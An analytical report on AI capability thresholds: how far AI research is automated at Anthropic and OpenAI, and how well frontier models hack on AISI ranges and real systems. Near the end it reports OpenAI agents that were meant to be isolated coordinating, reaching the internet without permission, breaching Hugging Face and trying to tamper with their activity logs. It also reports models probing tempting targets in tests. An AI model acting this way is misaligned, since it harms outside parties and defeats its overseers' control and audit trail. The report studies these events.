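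Making and releasing a pathogen takes a series of steps, some of them physical, so a model that excels at the written parts adds little if its user fails in the laboratory. Two things add to the danger. First, many people could try. If a thousand people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Second, someone who succeeds may need no further skill to cause harm. Chan and colleagues note that viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines.

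Mass persuasion is the least demanding case, because small effects add up. The number of people persuaded is roughly the number reached multiplied by the average effect. If an AI-written message reaches ten million voters and changes one vote in two hundred, it changes 50,000 votes, which could decide a close election. But reaching that many voters is itself a bottleneck, and opponents' messages may cancel much of the effect. This calculation also doesn't apply to persuading one particular person. Chan and colleagues worry about targeted persuasion of key decision-makers, which requires a high chance of success with someone who may not listen twice.

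AI research with no human involvement is the most demanding of the four, because AI systems must be able to do every essential task. But research can also succeed when nearly all attempts fail. A company can discard ninety-nine bad ideas and keep the hundredth, as long as it has the resources to test them all and can tell which one worked.

Research can also become much faster before AI removes every bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite modelling by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could set off an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks proved hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. Computing power, data, the length of training runs and coordination could still hold progress back. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited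 either by its raw inputs or by the ability to divide up and combine the work, whichever is scarcer. If so, a project that could keep only a thousand AI researchers usefully busy would gain little from having a million.

These structures put mass persuasion earlier than task features alone suggest, because it can do harm even at a low success rate. They put fully automated research later. Biology still comes late for AI acting alone, but this is less clear for people using AI.

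### How people fill the gaps

A person working with AI can reach a level of capability that neither could reach alone. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model helps explain why. In the model, the failure of any one step ruins the whole product, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

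Suppose a job has two tasks, its value is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other, and a person's quality at each task equals the share of the day she spends on it. Working alone, she splits the day evenly and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An AI system has a quality of 0.4 on the first task and 0.1 on the second, so alone it scores 0.04. If the AI takes over the first task, she can spend the whole day on the second, and together they score 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Neither can reach a threshold of 0.3 alone, but together they exceed it, even though the AI does the first task worse than she did.

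How much AI helps depends on which steps people can do themselves. An experienced biologist who lacks only some written knowledge may gain a lot from a chatbot, while an amateur who has never worked in a laboratory may remain stuck at the same physical step. Fraudsters who have a convincing story and a way to collect the money may need AI only for the programming. AI companies are unusually well placed because they already employ experts in every part of AI research and can move them to whatever AI does worst. Human help therefore lets AI speed up AI research sooner, but by definition it cannot bring forward research without humans.

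People may also hand over a step before AI is as good at it as they are. Demirer, Horton and colleagues show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) that this can be the cheapest arrangement when steps follow one another. In one of their examples, a data scientist could let AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report. Finding the data herself would take her time, while leaving it to the AI adds nothing to the checking at the end. So it can make sense to leave that step to the AI even if she is better at it and comparative advantage may suggest that she do it herself.

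Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this in data on how people use AI at work. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps. The evidence is indirect, because a language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation. If the same happens in AI research, companies could stop checking intermediate results while their staff are still better than AI at some of the steps.

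### Does AI 2027 ignore Amdahl's law?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes that automated research will greatly speed up AI progress. It forecasts a 5-fold speed-up from an AI that matches the best engineers at all research coding, 25-fold from one that can do the job of the best human researcher, and eventually as much as 2,000-fold. Steve Newman, who writes about AI, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work. By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at its old pace, and a 2,000-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 0.05% does.

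The forecasters had anticipated this objection. They imagined an AI that was superb at choosing experiments but did nothing to speed up running them, which took half of researchers' time. Progress could still more than double, because each experiment would teach the researchers more. This is a fair point, since the law describes only how fast people get through a fixed list of work and ignores that they could choose a better list. Newman replied that AI research has many dissimilar parts, such as collecting data and designing tests, and that good choices cannot compensate for all of them. He also expected skill at choosing experiments to arrive late.

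Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the most effective reply. He argued that each milestone in *AI 2027* refers to the weakest skill that would otherwise hold research back. On this reading, an AI that can replace the best researchers must already handle every task that could become a bottleneck. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But he added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

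The reply succeeds, but it shifts the disagreement from how fast research would go after a milestone to how long AI would take to reach it. Newman remained unsure how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such large speed-ups were possible with a nearly fixed supply of computing power and data. Lifland expected AI's skills to be more even than Newman did. He pointed out that months-long coding projects also have few intermediate results that are easy to check, so AI may not master them much earlier than vaguer work.

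Greenblatt thought that an AI able to replace the best researchers would probably have to match or beat human experts at nearly everything except vision. Such a system would almost certainly be an expert hacker already, and probably a skilled persuader. If he is right, expert hacking would arrive before the most advanced levels of research automation, almost by definition. But it could arrive before or after the large, partial speed-ups that companies could get while people still do the work AI can't.

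### Can gradual progress produce sudden danger?

If AI can already do nine of the ten steps in a chain, a modest improvement in the tenth could complete a dangerous capability with little warning. Suppose nine steps each succeed 95% of the time and the tenth improves from 1% to 90%. The chance of completing the chain then rises from 0.6% to 57%. AI would have had the other nine skills for some time, so the danger would be large as soon as it appeared.

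Even when all the steps improve together, success at the whole task stays low at first and then rises steeply. With ten equal steps, the whole task succeeds 0.1% of the time when each step succeeds 50% of the time, 3% when each succeeds 70% of the time, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%. A safety test that scored only complete attacks would show almost no change as success at each step rose from 50% to 70%. Organisations can change abruptly for similar reasons. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even though the machines improve smoothly. In a model by Demirer and colleagues, better AI may change little until it is good enough to make a different way of organising the work cheaper.

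Even if the curve is steep, the danger may take years to arrive, because its timing depends on how quickly AI improves at the last step, and that step may involve laboratory work or a long training run. People also make the increase more gradual, because anyone who can do the missing step can use AI's other nine skills before AI can work alone. Sudden danger is therefore most plausible where people can't or won't do the missing step, either because they are too slow, as in an attack on thousands of networks at once, or because they are unwilling, as when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes.

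There would probably be some warning before the last bottleneck in AI research disappeared. Under Amdahl's law, AI that did 90% of the work instantly would make research ten times faster, and AI that did 99% would make it a hundred times faster. The largest gains come last, but a tenfold speed-up would already be hard for a company to miss, though outsiders might miss it if the company kept its results private.

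Testing the separate steps of a task, and testing people who have AI help, would give earlier warning than waiting for an AI system to complete the whole task alone. Evaluators need to know what the steps are, but they had no full list for AI research when Newman looked for one in 2025. The best list he found, from Epoch AI, concentrated on experiments and, as far as he could tell, left out work such as creating data sets and building the simulated environments in which models train.

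## How much of AI research is automated now?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at leading AI companies and doing a growing share of research tasks without help. At Anthropic, they have probably helped double the pace at which new models improve, at least on tasks with clear instructions. People still choose research directions and make the most important decisions about training. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and Anthropic has kept much of the strongest evidence secret.

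### Tasks, research and progress

The share of research tasks that AI does, the speed of research and the speed of progress are easy to confuse. The speed of research is how much faster researchers finish their work with AI than without it. The speed of progress is how fast the models improve.

The share of research work that AI does, the speedup in that work and the speedup in AI progress can be very different numbers. Suppose AI takes over 80% of a research team's work and does it almost instantly. By Amdahl's law, the team works five times as fast. But it also needs computing power to test its ideas, and it has no more chips than before. If labour and computing power matter equally, the team finds better training methods √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. Models also improve because companies use more computing power to train them. If better methods and bigger training runs used to contribute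 equally, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, models now improve (2.2 + 1)/2, or 1.6, times as fast.

### The share of tasks done

Researchers used to measure AI's research ability mainly with tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) calculated the first time horizons by timing human experts on tasks that included RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The best models, such as OpenAI's o3, then had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Models have since outgrown many such tests. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026), meaning that better models no longer score much higher.

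Companies now also track how much of their own work AI does. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is a better measure of automation, because an engineer may plan and check every line of code AI writes. Neither figure measures how valuable the work was.

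In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

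OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that their performance was very uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, meaning to run finished models efficiently for users. So AI can do badly at one kind of programming even though programming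 is among its best skills.

### Why success rates are hard to compare over time

Researchers also changed what they asked the agents to do, which may account for part of the rise from 23% to 46%. Suppose a company delegates only two kinds of task, and its agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's researchers did delegate much more monitoring during 2026.

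Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. Suppose agents succeed at 50% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in spring, and at 70% and 30% in autumn. If researchers respond by raising hard tasks from 20% to 70% of what they delegate, the overall success rate stays at 42%. Such a shift is realistic, since OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes part of the problem, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

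OpenAI's September figures are somewhat uncertain because it used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent can therefore contribute to a long task well before it can complete one alone.

Results on a fixed set of tasks aren't affected by changes in what people delegate to AI, but the tasks soon become too easy for the best models. Companies could avoid both problems by giving old and new models the same sample of recent work.

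### The speed of research

Code is the easiest output to count, but it probably exaggerates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. He found that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, since much of the extra code may be of low value.

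Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a speed-up. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposes a demanding definition in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this definition, AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy to lose its AI and instead have technical staff who did everything four times faster, including thinking, writing and holding meetings. When it published the post, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

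Staff surveys don't settle how much of AI research is automated. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk from automated research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at estimating such effects. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Making a chart ten times faster, for example, adds little value if nobody needed the chart.

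Experiments that compare work with and without AI are more rigorous, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) found in February that software developers avoided submitting tasks to its study if they might have to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking Ubers. If developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most, such a study underestimates the speed-up.

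### The speed of progress at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the speed of progress inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it over eleven weeks from 12 August. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

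The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were roughly 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

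METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent gains look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

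METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was much less sure that AI had started it, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause.

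Outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. But it warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

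### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
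- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's earlier statements about how much AI speeds up research were more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, but its private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section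 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the true figure is above 2. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities. But the threshold applies as soon as Anthropic expects progress to double and has a plausible case that AI is the cause, so Cotra's reading is reasonable. Whether the figure is 1.9 or 2.1 matters for Anthropic's obligations but makes little difference to how fast the world has to adapt.

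### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates they would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

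Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, labour has to speed up by the square of the required improvement, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that after several months researchers would need a speed-up of about 10 times to sustain the higher pace. This would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes, which is more useful than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, but such reports have the same weaknesses as surveys.

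Anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up hard to believe has to reject some part of this argument. The most obvious candidate is the assumption that computing power for experiments did not accelerate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power too. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

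labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing power, labour would have to speed up 5.3-fold. If computing power also rises 2.5-fold, labour only has to speed up 2.5-fold, which on its own would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. This is consistent with METR's finding, which concerns computing power used for training rather than for experiments. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI was useful, AI also caused that part of the acceleration indirectly.

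In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a cause other than automated research for the faster rise in Anthropic's scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2025. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, but then did so by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method.

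This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, and METR thinks that non-AI factors probably played a part. METR and Cotra believe that AI now sustains the faster pace, but Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, so a lasting acceleration isn't proof of automation. The public evidence that Anthropic's progress accelerated is much stronger than the public evidence that AI caused it.

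### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of progress, the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures for 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on a sample of the company's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would have predicted a slowdown.

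The sevenfold figure is based on pretraining loss, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For years, most of OpenAI's progress came after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

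The slow period also makes the later improvement look more dramatic. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. On this view, much of the fall in loss was delayed progress, and AI need not have caused it. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

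The broader capability indexes do not show the same break in trend. On 5 December METR offered a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under this hypothesis, models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from thinking for longer. For now, the record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that automated research was the reason.

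### What could hold research back?

METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of this question too. The dispute is about whether a bottleneck will appear as AI does more of the work. The main candidates are computing power, judgement and diminishing returns.

Computing power limits how many ideas a company can test. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments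 must grow that much. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what will work in a large model, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI might help them improve those predictions.

Researchers with good judgement about which experiments to run need fewer of them, and so use less computing power. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking.

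People still make the larger decisions. OpenAI says its staff set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system. METR understood from its work at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers there saw "signs of life" that it might soon.

Diminishing returns would slow progress even if AI could do all the research, because each new improvement tends to take more work than the last. Economists describe how much improvement research yields with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 1, doubling the total research ever done doubles the efficiency of AI software. If r is 2, the same doubling makes the software four times as efficient.

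Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also provides more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. If those copies never duplicate one another's work and nothing else holds them back, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 0.7, the sixth doubling takes more than two years, so progress slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, the sixth takes about three and a half months, and if r is 1.9, it takes just over one month. Progress therefore keeps accelerating for as long as r stays above 1.

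Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

The estimates are very uncertain and come from a period when people did nearly all the research. They also describe what would happen after full automation. While people still do essential parts of the work, running more copies of an AI system adds less to total research effort, so an r above 1 does not mean an intelligence explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

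### Where AI research stands on the ladder

Leading companies have clearly reached the second rung of the ladder of automation, where researchers delegate well-specified tasks to AI. OpenAI's "research intern" fits that definition almost exactly. The agents still fail often, but OpenAI's researchers rely on them every day. By October the median researcher there was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August.

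The third rung is harder to judge. It is an Automated Coder that a company would choose to keep over all its software engineers, and the public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI has one. AI writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, but engineers still direct and review the work. OpenAI's agents fail about half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so losing every engineer would probably hurt the company more than losing AI. Anthropic may be much closer to the third rung if its internal models really speed up labour about tenfold.

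No company appears to have reached the fourth rung, where AI replaces the best researchers, or the fifth, where people contribute nothing. AI already shows some of the judgement that the fourth rung requires, but agents still do very little of the high-level planning. But progress can accelerate long before AI replaces the best researchers. If METR is right, Anthropic's rate of progress doubled while people were still directing the research.

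## Has AI reached expert-level hacking?

On most tests, AI systems can now hack as well as human experts, and they reached that level while people were still directing AI research. In November 2026 one of OpenAI's models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every attempt, without human help. Attackers have also started using AI in real operations. It is less clear how well AI would do against the best-defended real targets, where a security team can notice an attack and respond, or whether attackers will gain more from these skills than defenders will.

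### Time horizons for hacking

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimates how fast AI's time horizon for hacking is growing. It uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

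Two of AISI's choices make the horizons shorter. It required an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and it allowed each attempt only 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Under these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The token limit makes old and new models comparable, but it holds back the newest ones most, because they make better use of extra tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

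In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. If any single model is left out, the newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two models then beat the faster trend. Six of AISI's tasks would take an expert more than eight hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The horizon therefore rose sharply, but the longest task was only 12 hours, too short to measure how far. AISI also had few human timings for the six tasks, and in May it could not tell whether the two results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

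Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals to estimate a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. With ten million tokens, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, so the result depends heavily on the token budget. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reports an earlier estimate, from June 2025, of a six-minute 50% horizon for the best models and a doubling time of about five months. All three studies use METR's method and have its weaknesses, but all three found that the horizon has recently doubled at least twice a year.

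*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this scale (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and the evidence of a leap in that skill is weaker, partly because earlier models were already good at it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

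### Taking over whole networks

A real attack links many such tasks. To test this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in spring 2026 completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

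In this 32-step chain, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. An earlier version of Mythos Preview finished 3 times in 10. If the steps were equally hard and independent, it would have succeeded at each one about 96.3% of the time, and raising that to about 98.4% would have doubled its completion rate to 6 in 10.

These ranges were easier than real company networks because nobody was defending them and the model started with access to the network. AISI had also left a route through "The Last Ones" for the model to find.

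AISI removed that last advantage in a harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that defenders recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

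The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

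The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do so about one time in twenty. Occasional failures would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to make the public version refuse such work. The result is good evidence of what the model can do, but it does not show that a member of the public could use it to break into a company.

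### Well-protected real systems

A simulated network contains only what its builders put there, so tests on real products are a useful check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, which the security firm ran in cooperation with OpenAI. The firm gave the model 226 challenges involving current software and devices, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

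Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the predictions of difficulty were imperfect. It solved none in the top "elite" group. While attempting the challenges, the model also found previously unknown flaws in widely used products. One was in a popular open-source database system, including the latest release at the time, and would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the affected organisations. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its skills did not extend to fully hardened targets, which have every available protection in place.

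OpenAI's own assessment went further. Its safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model can meet in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

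In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. In expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The two assessments are hard to fully reconcile because they used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. In the browser attack that Irregular describes, for example, the testers had turned off one of the browser's main protections, whereas OpenAI reports an attack that got past that kind of protection. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's rating. The evidence suggests that AI can defeat some well-protected systems but cannot yet do so reliably.

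Stealth has improved much less than other hacking skills. On Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If this is still true, a test without a security team leaves out the part of hacking that AI is worst at.

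### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its AI in a spying operation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the operation the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a contractor that argues for more American spending on this kind of technology, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. But its claim that AI carries out much of the intrusion while people make the critical decisions is plausible.

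In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents on hacking tests, each supposedly cut off from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents found a way to coordinate, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human attacker was involved. The agents obtained private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

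The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence of what AI can do alone than the espionage campaign, because no person chose the target or directed the attack. It also shows that hacking skill can cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI later gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A more skilled model can therefore be better behaved, at least in tests that its developer designed after a known failure.

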